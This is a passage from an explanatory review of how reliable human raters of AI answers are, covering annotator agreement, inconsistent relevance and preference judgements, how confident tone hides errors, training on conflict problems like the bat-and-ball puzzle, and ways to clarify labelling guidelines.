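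Haste could still have done some harm. People usually slow down on hard items, so the disputed tweets may include some hard ones that took longer and others that somebody rushed, which would make the average time look ordinary. The raters also had no deadline, and a first look is often enough to judge a tweet. We therefore can't infer much from this result about what would happen if a company halved the time for checking a chatbot's answer.

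Abdulmumin and colleagues also looked for signs that annotators were repeating the same label without much thought. The average length of a run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in training to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh batches. The trend was clear for two annotators and weaker for the third. Runs of five or more also became more common from the fifth batch on.

But runs get longer whenever an annotator uses one label more often. If tweets come in random order and the annotator gives label *i* to a share *p*ᵢ of them, the average run is

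1 / (1 − Σ*p*ᵢ²).

The finished dataset is about 42% neutral, 41% negative and 15% positive, which gives an average run of 1.56. An annotator who read every tweet carefully and labelled 60% neutral, 28% negative and 12% positive would average 1.83. So the longer runs might mean that two annotators had become more willing to choose "neutral", or that the later batches contained more neutral tweets. Runs would be evidence of labelling without paying attention if they were longer than expected from the annotator's own mix of labels for that batch.

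### Did the annotators work together?

The researchers' main finding concerns the time between the first and the last of the three labels on a tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under a minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than a day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that annotators who label a tweet at the same time have similar energy levels and read borderline cases in a similar way, and that no other sessions have shifted their standards between one annotator's label and the next. The researchers also state that each annotator worked independently and couldn't see the others' labels.

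Three people working independently are unlikely to have labelled 901 tweets, a quarter of the total, within a minute of each other. An annotator who takes 20 seconds per tweet and a colleague who takes 21 will be a minute apart after 60 tweets, even if they start at the same moment and never pause. If the students had only started together, many more tweets should have been labelled a few minutes apart, but only 120 fall between one minute and an hour. The simplest explanation is that they sat together, or were on a call, and went through the list together. They could have discussed the tweets even though the platform hid their labels from each other.

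The level of agreement supports the same conclusion. A kappa of 0.98 means that about 98% of labels matched. Shared energy levels don't explain why three people would agree almost perfectly on a task with so many ambiguous cases, when the crowdworkers Abercrombie and colleagues tested changed about a quarter of their own answers in two weeks. Nor does a change in standards explain why kappa drops from 0.98 to 0.80 once the labels are more than a minute apart and then stays there for up to a day.

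If the annotators labelled the 901 tweets together, the kappa of about 0.68 for the other tweets would be the better estimate of how far they agreed when they worked alone. Less collaboration might also explain part of the decline in agreement over the seven batches. The three labels on a tweet were on average less than a day apart in the first two batches and more than 20 days apart by the seventh. The annotators may have worked together in March and separately in May, so that agreement fell towards the level it would have had if they had always worked alone. The fifth batch's agreement of 0.64 is almost exactly the figure for tweets labelled more than a day apart.

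This is an unconfirmed inference from the times, which the platform may instead have recorded incorrectly. There may also have been real drift, since the fall from 0.80 to 0.65 needs an explanation too. But all three annotators had labelled the same number of tweets before reaching any given one, so drift that comes with practice would lower agreement only if they drifted in different directions. With that kind of drift, the number of days between their labels shouldn't matter much.

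Abdulmumin and colleagues released the times with the data, so other researchers can check whether the three student annotators paused at the same tweets and resumed together. A better test would be to have the same students relabel a sample of the 901 tweets alone. Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having annotators label at the same time, which should improve the labels if they are right about shared context. But if the students were conferring, labeling at the same time would raise kappa whether or not the labels improved.

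### The same document, judged twice

Judgements of the same item by the same rater show consistency more directly than agreement between raters, which can fall for many reasons. Sometimes a rater sees an item twice by accident. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), an American programme for testing search engines, has assessors judge thousands of documents for relevance to set topics, and its collections contain many copies of the same news story or web page. Scholer, Turpin and Sanderson, in *Quantifying Test Collection Quality Based on the Consistency of Relevance Judgements* (2011), used software to find the copies and checked whether assessors had judged them alike.

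The same assessor often judged two copies of a document differently. Among pairs in which the assessor judged at least one copy relevant, the two judgements differed in 15–19% of pairs on a two-way scale. On a scale that separated partly from highly relevant, they differed in 19% of pairs in one web collection and 24% in the other. About 3% of the pairs in a sample that the researchers checked by hand weren't true duplicates, which is too few to explain the result.

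A fairly small error rate is enough to produce such figures. If an assessor misses a random share *m* of relevant documents but never marks an irrelevant one as relevant, the two judgements will differ in 2*m*/(1 + *m*) of the pairs with at least one "relevant" judgement. An *m* of about 10% is enough to give 19%. The rate of inconsistent pairs also varied a great deal by topic. In the two web collections, about a quarter of the topics with enough duplicates to test had more inconsistent pairs than chance would explain.

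When assessors judged two copies of a document inconsistently, the copies tended to be further apart in the judging order. In one web collection, an average of 457 documents separated the copies in inconsistent pairs, compared with 207 in consistent ones. The average gap was larger for inconsistent pairs in all five sets of documents, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. Assessors were also more consistent when they had seen a similar document shortly before the second copy, presumably because it reminded them of their earlier decision. Scholer and colleagues conclude that assessors either forgot their criteria or changed them. The records don't show which happened, and because they don't include breaks, they can't show whether tiredness contributed.

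Remembering an earlier judgement makes assessors more consistent but not necessarily more accurate. For one year's topics, a different team judged documents by running searches and going through the ranked results. Its judgements differed for only 8% of pairs of duplicate documents, compared with the usual 16%. Duplicates probably appeared close together in those results, so assessors may have repeated their earlier judgements.

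Each judgement also depended a little on the one before. In the larger web collection, assessors rejected the first copy of a document and accepted the second 3% of the time overall, but 8% of the time when they had just judged another document relevant. Since the two copies had the same content, this suggests that assessors tend to repeat their last answer. This tendency would also produce long runs of identical labels, even from someone who reads every item.

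Scholer and colleagues then ranked the competing search engines twice, first using the relevant documents from the first half of the judging order and then using those from the second. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For the 2006 collection, tau was 0.61, meaning the two rankings put about one pair of engines in five in opposite orders. In 1,000 random splits of the same judgements, tau never fell below 0.76. This doesn't establish that the assessors drifted, because the judging order also grouped documents by origin in some collections, and an engine might do better on one newspaper than another.

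### Labels that change after months

*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports an even longer gap between rounds. One expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "contact", "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times for each myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months.

The expert divided the myths fairly consistently from one reading to the next, with kappas between 0.47 and 0.73 depending on the myth, but didn't label the parts consistently (0.17 to 0.29). Many of the changes followed a pattern. In two of the myths, the expert used much the same functions in each reading but often started them one step earlier or later. The expert had devised the scheme, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain the inconsistency.

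Shvets argues that the time between readings can't explain why labels were less stable than divisions, because it was the same for both. But a person could forget what they had called a passage sooner than where it began. The study also had only one reader, who used category names without written definitions, so the task was very different from applying a guideline about medicine doses. The study is more relevant to vague labels such as "unhelpful". A rater might pick out the same troublesome sentence in an answer each time but label it differently.

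### Choosing between the same two answers again

A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) directly measured how consistent people are in preference comparisons. Participants compared two chatbot answers to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

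The ten raters chose the same answer both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons (68%). When they had first called an answer "much better", they chose it again 74% of the time (34 of 46), compared with 59% (17 of 29) when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, this difference could be chance. The 95% Wilson interval for the overall rate runs from about 57% to 77%, but it is too narrow because the 75 judgements came from only ten people.

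The other 24 comparisons may not all have been reversals, because switching to "about the same" also counted as a change. If people had answered at random the second time, with about as many ties as in the study as a whole (18%), they would have matched their first choice about 41% of the time. So their preferences were real but weak. Ignoring ties, someone who picks their usual favourite 80% of the time will make the same choice twice in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases. Even a reward model that always predicted this person's usual favourite would be right about only 80% of their choices.

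The instructions asked people which answer they would rather receive, so none of these changes is strictly a lapse in following a rule. Because of the instability, the researchers tested their models only on clear preferences. That gives cleaner data but leaves out the close calls, and about a quarter of the clear preferences had changed too.

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, report that ratings were highly stable in a test that looks similar. Eight annotators rated how alike two chatbot answers were on a five-point scale, and each saw three pairs again with the answers in reverse order. They gave the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning. Every repeated rating was within one point of the first.

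The two results are similar: Qiu and colleagues' exact matches came to between 67% and 79%, close to the preference test's 68%. Qiu and colleagues call this high stability partly because none of the changes was large, whereas the preference test counted even a one-point move from "slightly better" to "about the same" as a failure to choose the same side. Their annotators could also see a pair again after only 12 other items, or about nine minutes at their average pace, so they may have remembered it. They were judging how similar two texts were, not which they preferred. A company that wants to know whether its raters' preferences last would learn more from the three-day preference test, although it was small.

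### Different scores for identical answers

Scores can vary more on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings used in RLHF don't express a real preference. They searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, for cases where one person had scored nearly the same exchange twice. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. The researchers then kept only the 44 cases where the prompt, response and model were identical. The scores in these differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90.

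Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases for their inconsistency, so the cases can suggest why people score identical content differently, but not how often they do. The researchers sorted the cases into four groups.

| Classification | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person had no real preference | 25 (57%) | A polite greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 |
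| Constructed preference: the person formed a view on the spot | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact: the person misread the answer or the task | 4 (9%) | A response that only repeated the user's question | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63 and 85 |

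The second group is the easiest to accept. A rater could reasonably find a neutral answer about a controversial celebrity balanced one day and evasive the next.

The first group depends heavily on the researchers' own judgement. They classified all 18 greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they couldn't think of a preference anyone could plausibly have about them. They then treat the close link between content type and classification as support for their scheme, but their method made that link very likely. Some of these cases have simpler explanations. A person who gives a polite reply 50 points one day and 100 the next may mean "fine" both times, if nobody has told them what 50 stands for. One rater scored an accurate answer about whether one can bury a geocache (a box hidden for a treasure hunt) at 89 and 15, and may have misread it once.

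Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently and that nobody can observe what a rater was thinking. They reject inattention as the main explanation, partly because raters who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. But passing a check shows only that a rater was attentive at that moment. A better test would be to ask raters soon after the second rating why they had changed their score.

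### Correcting errors or changing whose views count

Ghafouri and colleagues also tested the effect of removing highly inconsistent annotators from PluriHarms, a different dataset in which 100 annotators scored how harmful various prompts were. Without those annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts.

No annotator in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the researchers compared seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged three of the pairs to be the same request in different words. On those three, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to another version of the same request. At least one of those scores must be a mistake, or close to it. In the other four pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so an attentive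 annotator should score them differently. A measure based only on the size of the gap could count that difference as inconsistency.

Annotators with above-median inconsistency also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average than the rest. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is more than random noise, which would leave the average about the same. If they are right, unreliable ratings make harmful prompts look safer than they are, and removing those ratings corrects the error.

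The scale itself could produce much the same pattern, though. An annotator who scores every prompt between 90 and 100 can never give two scores 15 points apart, even without reading the prompts. Annotators with moderate views use the middle of the scale, where their scores can move in either direction. A filter based on the size of these differences would therefore tend to keep strict annotators and remove moderate ones, however carefully each group worked.

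Some verdicts would change even if the researchers removed annotators at random. If eight of 15 annotators call a prompt harmful and seven don't, dropping six at random flips the majority about 38% of the time. To show that the filter does more than reduce the number of annotators, the 18.6% has to be clearly higher than the share of verdicts that change when the same number are removed at random.

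Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, which is some evidence that the filter wouldn't exclude a particular social group. It would still exclude lenient people more often than strict ones, whatever their background, and people can be lenient about harm after careful thought.

An investigator could find out why the inconsistent annotators give lower harm scores by having them rate the same prompts again and keeping only the prompts they score the same both times. If their scores on those prompts are as high as everyone else's, their leniency probably came from careless or confused ratings, and removing those ratings makes the data more accurate. If their scores are still lower, these annotators really see less harm, and removing them changes whose views the model learns. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether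 their filter would lead to a better reward model.

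## Does training help raters notice cues that contradict each other?

In the paracetamol pair, response A sounds authoritative but gives a dangerous dose. Its tone and dose are inconsistent cues, meaning features of one item that point to different judgements. Raters have a guideline for which matters more, but they can only apply it after noticing the conflict. They notice the tone at once, while the dose takes a minute or two to check. Training might make raters more suspicious when cues conflict, but it might also make them suspicious of every response.

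### Confident answers and missed errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested how an answer's tone affects the errors that people report. They had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. For some answers, a hidden instruction told the models to sound either unsure of the subject or authoritative and persuasive. Baseline answers had no such instruction. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained any of seven kinds of error, and were told to use Wikipedia or Google to check for factual errors. The researchers also checked 300 of the answers themselves.

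| Tone of the answer | Crowdworkers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Baseline | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught about 57% of the errors in hesitant answers, 21% in baseline answers and 9% in assertive ones.

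The researchers' own rates are rough because their 300 answers covered five versions of the instruction (the other two varied how complex the language was), leaving about 60 answers for each rate. For assertive answers, the 95% Wilson interval is roughly 15% to 37%, far above what the crowdworkers reported. For hesitant answers, it is about 6% to 25%, which includes the crowdworkers' figure. The crowdworkers therefore clearly missed errors in the assertive answers but may have missed few in the hesitant ones.

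The hidden instruction changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Hesitant answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims, so they had fewer chances to be wrong. That can't explain why crowdworkers reported more errors in them, but it does mean that people weren't judging the same mistakes in different tones. A cleaner test would put the same wrong dose into a hesitant sentence and a confident one.

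Haste may explain some of the misses. Crowdworkers earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and their median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical crowdworker spent less than two minutes and 50 seconds reading two answers, answering seven questions about each, and doing any searching. The pay was the same for every tone, so haste alone can't explain the difference between tones. It might have made people rely more on tone, but Hosking and colleagues didn't test this by varying the pay or the time.

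In an earlier part of the same study, crowdworkers failed to follow a written rule. They were supposed to judge each kind of error separately, and the instructions included the rule that a correct but irrelevant answer should still pass on factual accuracy. The researchers then slipped in answers to a different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often than they should have. The researchers suspect that people formed a first impression of the whole answer and let it influence their other ratings. The researchers did not ask crowdworkers to repeat the rule, so some of these errors may have come from forgetting or misreading it.

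A separate group scored the same answers from one to five by whatever criteria they liked. A refusal lowered the score by about 0.95 points, bad formatting by 0.76 and a factual error by only 0.35. This group had no guidelines to break. The calculation includes only the factual errors that other crowdworkers had noticed, so it probably understates how much people mind an error once they know about it.

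Scores tracked errors more closely when the person scoring an answer had just checked it for errors. Checking may have drawn people's attention to errors they would otherwise have missed. But a person who dislikes an answer might report more errors in it and score it lower, which would produce the same pattern.

### Certainty or the absence of doubt

Training on this problem would have to tell raters what to watch for, and "a confident tone" could mean either using phrases that express certainty (strengtheners) or avoiding phrases that express doubt (weakeners). *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) made this distinction when it compared the responses that people had chosen and rejected in datasets of human preferences. Rejected responses contained slightly more strengtheners than chosen ones, so people weren't drawn to claims of certainty. They did penalise weakeners, and a reward model gave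 text with weakeners an average score of −1.86.

People may therefore be responding more to the absence of doubt than to expressions of confidence. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, cite earlier findings that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. Response A in the paracetamol pair could be a plain statement, in which case a rater who had learned to be wary of "definitely" and "I'm certain" would find no such cue in it.

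Rathi and colleagues ran a newer test of wording in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They gave bilingual people some of the hardest geography questions from a trivia website, along with the opening words of a model's reply, such as "I think it's", but not the answer. Participants then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves, with little but the wording to go on. They relied heavily on confidently worded replies in every language. They were also more likely to disregard an expression of doubt in Japanese than its English translation, perhaps because Japanese speakers hedge so often that a hedge is a weaker sign of doubt.

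The test measured reliance and didn't ask anyone to find an error, so it can't replace the experiment on tone. But it is relevant to how much attention raters should pay to confident wording. Rathi and colleagues had three models answer thousands of exam questions and include an expression of certainty or doubt in each reply. GPT-4o was wrong in about 15% of its strongly worded replies, and was slightly more accurate in those than in its other replies. The two Llama models were wrong in 39% and 49% of their strongly worded replies, and their accuracy was about the same however they phrased the reply. A rater who learned how far to trust one model's tone could easily misjudge the next model's.

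People also disagreed about how certain a phrase sounds. When three annotators per language sorted GPT-4o's replies into weak, moderate and strong certainty, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was only 0.45 in English and 0.26 in Mandarin.

### Problems with a tempting wrong answer

Psychologists have studied training more thoroughly with conflict problems, in which an appealing cue points to the wrong answer. The best known is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

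Most people say ten cents. But the bat would then cost $1.10, and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, the bat costs *x* + 1.00, so

*x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10,

which gives 2*x* = 0.10 and a price of five cents. Anyone who has studied algebra at school can solve this equation. People go wrong because $1.10 splits so easily into a dollar and ten cents that they never write it down.

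In a base-rate problem, the tempting cue is a stereotype. For example, a group contains 996 businessmen and four firemen, and someone picked at random is brave. Asked whether he is more likely to be a businessman or a fireman, many people say a fireman. But businessmen outnumber firemen by 249 to one, so bravery would have to be 249 times as common among firemen for the two answers to be equally likely.

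Researchers usually mix in no-conflict versions, where the tempting answer is correct. If a shop has 150 pens and pencils, of which 100 are pens, subtracting gives the right number of pencils. In the base-rate version, the group has 996 firemen and four businessmen. Someone who gets the conflict problems right by always rejecting the obvious answer will get these wrong.

The paracetamol pair is built like a conflict problem. In the matching no-conflict pair, the better-written response would also give the right dose. Raters probably see many more pairs of this second kind.

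### A first answer and a considered one

Training could help with conflict problems in two ways. People might still think of the tempting answer first but learn to stop and correct it, or the right answer might start coming to mind first. Only the second would help much when people have no time to stop.

The two-response method separates these possibilities by asking for two answers to each problem. In *From bias to sound intuiting* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2021), participants first memorised a pattern of four crosses in a grid. They then had eight seconds to read and answer a bat-and-ball problem, which people usually need more than 30 seconds to solve correctly. After picking out the pattern from four options, they answered the same problem again with no time limit. The deadline and the memory task left little room for calculation in the first answer.

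The researchers tested participants before and after a short training session of two or three problems of the same type. After each problem, the trained group read the right answer and an explanation of why the common wrong answer was wrong. The control group tried the same problems without explanations. The first experiment had 84 participants and the second 90, after the researchers excluded people who already knew the answer to the original problem.

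A later experiment applied the same method to base-rate problems. Its 101 participants had three seconds to give their first answer. The table shows how often people solved conflict problems correctly in each of the three experiments.

| Experiment and group | First answer, before | First answer, after | Considered answer, before | Considered answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat-and-ball 1, trained | 11.2% | 41.2% | 13.8% | 48.2% |
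| Bat-and-ball 1, control | 11.5% | 23.4% | 17.2% | 26.6% |
| Bat-and-ball 2, trained | 8.3% | 54.0% | 15.3% | 62.5% |
| Bat-and-ball 2, control | 5.2% | 11.3% | 6.4% | 12.1% |
| Base-rate, trained | 27.0% | 75.3% | 53.5% | 86.3% |
| Base-rate, control | 39.6% | 45.8% | 59.6% | 70.2% |

The control groups improved a little from practice alone, but the trained groups improved much more. The trained groups' first answers improved almost as much as their considered ones in the bat-and-ball experiments, and more in the base-rate experiment. When people who had benefited from the bat-and-ball training solved a problem, they usually had the right answer within eight seconds (in 78% of cases in the first experiment and 75% in the second). So the training mostly changed which answer came to mind first.

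Boissin and colleagues argue that people already knew the algebra but hadn't been using it, and that the five-minute explanation showed them where it applied. If so, the original errors were much like lapses, and similar training would probably do less for a rater who has never understood how tablet strengths work.

Training didn't work for everyone. In the first experiment, 44% of the trained group kept giving wrong answers throughout, as did 32% in the second. Some of them may still have learned something, because in the second experiment, trained people who still gave the wrong first answer became much less sure of it. Before training, they were 4.6 points less confident in these answers than in their correct answers to no-conflict problems. Afterwards, they were 29.7 points less confident. The first experiment showed no reliable change of this kind. If such doubt carried over to rating,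 it could be almost as useful as knowing the answer, because a rater who doubts a dose can look it up.

### Two months later, and on other problems

The 34 of 47 trained people who came back two months after the second bat-and-ball experiment had kept most of their improvement. Their first answers were right 6.4% of the time before training, 57.8% just after it, and 40.0% two months later. For their considered answers, the figures were 12.3%, 66.4% and 51.5%.

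The researchers checked whether better performers had been more likely to return, but they compared only scores from before the training. Of the 27 people who had improved, 22 returned (81%), compared with nine of the 15 who had kept giving wrong answers (60%), so the whole group would probably have done a little worse at two months than the people who came back. The retest also had no control group, because the controls had read the explanations at the end of the original experiment.

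A second training session, straight after the retest, raised the accuracy of first answers to 69.5%, higher than after the first session. The gains from the base-rate training faded similarly. First-answer accuracy fell from 76.5% to 58.8% over two months, but a second session only restored it to its earlier level.

The training helped much less with other types of problem. Bat-and-ball training didn't help with questions such as "If you overtake the runner in second place, what place are you in?" (the answer is second, though first is tempting), or with simple arithmetic word problems. Base-rate training didn't transfer to other types either.

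Training did help with a close variant of the trained problem. In this variant, a bat and two balls cost $2.60, and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls together. How much does one ball cost? Anyone who has only learned to halve the tempting answer of 60 cents will say 30 cents, but the right answer is 15. The accuracy of first answers to such problems rose by 23 percentage points in the trained group and six in the control group. So people had learned something about how the problem works, but they could apply it only to problems that work the same way.

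This suggests that practice on paracetamol doses might help raters with ibuprofen doses but not with an answer that misstates a legal deadline. To get around this lack of transfer, Boissin and colleagues propose a series of short lessons, each on one type of problem. Their own lesson took less than five minutes and needed no teacher. A company could give its raters several such lessons, but it would have to know in advance which conflicts they would meet.

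The bat-and-ball problem also differs from the paracetamol pair because everything needed to solve it is in the question, whereas the correct dose isn't in either response. Practice can't help a rater recall a dose they never knew. At best, it will remind them to look it up, and they will still need time to do so.

### What people learn from being told the answer

Some experiments train people without explanations, giving them only the correct answer after each attempt and leaving them to work out which cues to trust.

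*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants saw pairs of texts, one written by a person and one generated by an AI system. They decided which was which and rated their confidence from one to seven. One group got feedback and another didn't. Without feedback, the more confident people were, the less often they were right, so whatever made them feel sure was misleading them. The group with feedback didn't show this pattern. In both groups, people answered more quickly when they were more confident.

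A company's advice to slow down when unsure doesn't help with mistakes that raters make quickly and confidently. Wen and colleagues found similar mistakes in their reading task, where evaluators who checked the trained model's answers accepted more wrong ones with complete confidence.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to discount a persuasive source. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability and other subjects, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant for up to five minutes each. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded participants in the fifth.

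When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they sided with the assistant 67% of the time if it had been consistently right and 21% of the time if it had been consistently wrong. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable effect of the assistant's record, even though people had up to 20 minutes in total to weigh its arguments across four conversations.

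The people who got feedback may not have learned to spot a bad argument either, because they could do well just by remembering that this assistant was usually wrong. In a further experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced some of the conversations with only the assistant's answer. The assistant's record mattered about as much in those cases, which suggests that people were learning how far to trust the source. Raters have less opportunity to do this because they often judge anonymous responses from several models.

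Feedback can also teach people to trust an assistant they shouldn't. In the first experiment, an assistant that had been right four times could persuade people of a false answer on the fifth question. Only 24 people faced this situation, but the effect was large.

The same could happen with tone. If 85% of a model's confident answers are right, as in GPT-4o's strongly worded replies, feedback on a random sample will mostly reward a rater for trusting them. The same difficulty arises with rare targets in visual search, where feedback after every trial made people more reluctant to report anything. Feedback meant to teach raters about inconsistent cues probably has to include many more conflicts than they meet in ordinary work. Half of the main problems in the base-rate experiment were conflict problems, as were at least half of those in the bat-and-ball experiments.

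### When more flags make a rater worse

Suppose training raises a rater's hit rate from 60% to 75%. If the false alarm rate also rises, from 10% to 25%, the rater has become worse at the job. Sensitivity was

d′ = 0.253 − (−1.282) ≈ 1.53

before the training and is

d′ = 0.674 − (−0.674) ≈ 1.35

after it. The rater catches more violations only because they now flag more of everything. They could have done better without any training by lowering their threshold for flagging. At the original d′, a false alarm rate of 25% goes with a hit rate of about 81%.

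Whether anyone notices depends on the test used to evaluate the training.

| Share of test items that are violations | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 5% | 88.5% | 75% |

A trainer who tests raters only on answers that contain violations will report a gain of 15 percentage points. On a test where half the answers contain violations, the training makes no difference to accuracy. In a normal day's work, where perhaps one answer in 20 contains a violation, it lowers accuracy by 13.5 points. Out of 1,000 such answers, a rater flags 125 before training, of which 30 are real violations, and 275 after training, of which about 38 are real. The share of flagged answers that contain real violations therefore falls from 24% to 14%.

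Lessons about tone could easily lead raters to misjudge accurate answers. Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in about a quarter of the assertive answers, so a rater who had learned to treat confidence as a sign of error would be wrong about the other three-quarters.

In the bat-and-ball and base-rate experiments, people's first answers to no-conflict problems stayed right about 94–96% of the time after training. If they had only learned to distrust the obvious answer, they would have started getting these problems wrong. This is the strongest evidence here that training can help people tell two kinds of case apart, even when they have to answer quickly.

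The text-detection experiment avoided the problem differently. Each pair contained one text by a person and one by an AI system, so calling one machine-written meant calling the other human, and participants couldn't improve their scores by becoming more suspicious in general. The same is true of preference comparisons if raters have to choose one response, though a rater could still learn to choose the plainer response every time. To detect that habit, a test must include pairs in which the more polished response is the accurate one.

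### Which part of the training worked

In the bat-and-ball and base-rate experiments, people practised on the same type of problem they were later tested on, and learned the correct answer soon after each attempt. They also read why the tempting answer was wrong. The control groups got neither the answers nor the reasons, so the experiments can't show which of the two mattered.

Jones and colleagues changed whom people trusted by giving them correct answers, without teaching them how to spot bad advice. But learning whom to trust is easier than learning to see a conflict within an answer. To learn the latter, people may also need an explanation, just as someone told only that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs five cents won't learn from that how to price a bat and two balls.

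The number of examples may matter too. The second bat-and-ball experiment used three explained problems instead of two, and first answers improved by 46 percentage points instead of 30. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.09), but individual results suggest that people needed some practice before they could apply the lesson. In the first experiment, many of those who improved still got the first few problems after training wrong. In the second, those who improved usually got the first or second one right.

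Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, several examples and a trained group of annotators could reduce the influence of first impressions. They didn't test this, and none of the experiments described here measured how trained AI raters perform under a time limit. The bat-and-ball and base-rate experiments used trained participants and a strict deadline, but the problems took seconds to read and needed no outside information. The experiment on tone used realistic AI answers, but gave all crowdworkers the same instructions and no deadline.

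## Which changes to guidelines, tasks and checks reduce rating errors?

A company that wants fewer rating errors has to start with the guideline, because raters can't learn from training what "serious" means if the guideline doesn't define it. The company then has to choose its raters, design the questions, decide how many people judge each item and check the labels as they come in. These steps prevent different errors. For example, adding a second rater doesn't help if both misread the same rule, and a rater may still skip the look-up when the definition is clear.

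### Finding the gaps in a guideline

People who write guidelines know what they meant, so they easily overlook what they left out. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) tested a procedure called find-resolve-label, in which workers look for these gaps before labeling starts. In the find stage, workers read the draft instructions, search the web for examples that the instructions don't settle, and give each one a short tag naming the problem. In the resolve stage, the person who commissioned the work marks some of these examples "yes" or "no", and the software adds them to the instructions. In the label stage, workers do the task with the expanded instructions.

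The researchers tried this with the question "Is there a dog in this image?", which leaves open whether wolves, cartoons and robot dogs count. One worker submitted a picture of a Chihuahua tagged "toy dog". The researchers had thought only of children's toys, and learned that the term also covers small breeds. Another worker sent a picture of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as a television bounty hunter known as Dog.

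They then wrote three questions about dogs and gave each two possible intentions, making six tasks. In one task, the person asking also wanted wolves and foxes to count, because the images would train a system to avoid animals. Nine workers judged each image under each of five versions of the instructions.

| What workers saw with the question | Average accuracy over the six tasks | Accuracy when wolves and foxes counted as dogs |
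|---|---|---|
| No examples | 72.4% | 70.1% |
| Random examples | 78.1% | 66.4% |
| Pictures of ambiguous cases | 85.8% | 89.5% |
| Tags for ambiguous cases | 89.3% | 91.0% |
| Pictures and tags | 88.6% | 87.0% |

Ambiguous examples helped more than random ones, and a tag such as "robot dog" worked slightly better than a picture of one. Workers also applied the examples to similar cases. After they learned in the wolf-and-fox task that robot dogs didn't count, their accuracy on stuffed toys rose from 22% to at least 89%, although they had seen no stuffed-toy examples. But their accuracy on ordinary dogs fell from 100% to 96% with pictures and 91% with tags, so a clarification can also make people doubt easy cases.

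A company should probably expect smaller gains than these. The researchers chose the clarifying examples themselves, and the test images covered many of the same categories, so workers had in effect already seen some of the answers, whereas people who rate a chatbot keep seeing new kinds of responses.

The find stage needs few workers. Fifteen workers who could see each other's submissions produced 14 valid examples, five of them both distinct and useful. In the paracetamol case, a rater might submit an answer that gives a wrong dose and then refers the user to the leaflet. The company could then add a sentence to the guidelines saying that mentioning the leaflet doesn't make a wrong dose less serious. It would have to choose its additions carefully, though, because longer instructions may make people neglect the existing rules.

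### Teaching and selecting raters together

An ordinary qualification test removes people who don't know the rules without teaching them. In *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) found such a test inadequate when they asked crowdworkers whether a sentence showed that a person had lived in a particular place. The official rules are less obvious than the question, since a national official, for example, counts as living in her country but a city official doesn't count as living in her city. In early trials, many workers hurried through the training and then showed they hadn't understood the rules.

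The researchers replaced the training with a version that both taught workers and screened them. Workers read about one concept, answered a question on it and got immediate feedback before moving on to the next. They then took a six-question quiz, and anyone who failed twice had to leave. The researchers also rewrote the instructions as five rules with short names, so people could refer to them easily. The training paid a dollar, so at the intended wage of about $7 an hour it took roughly nine minutes.

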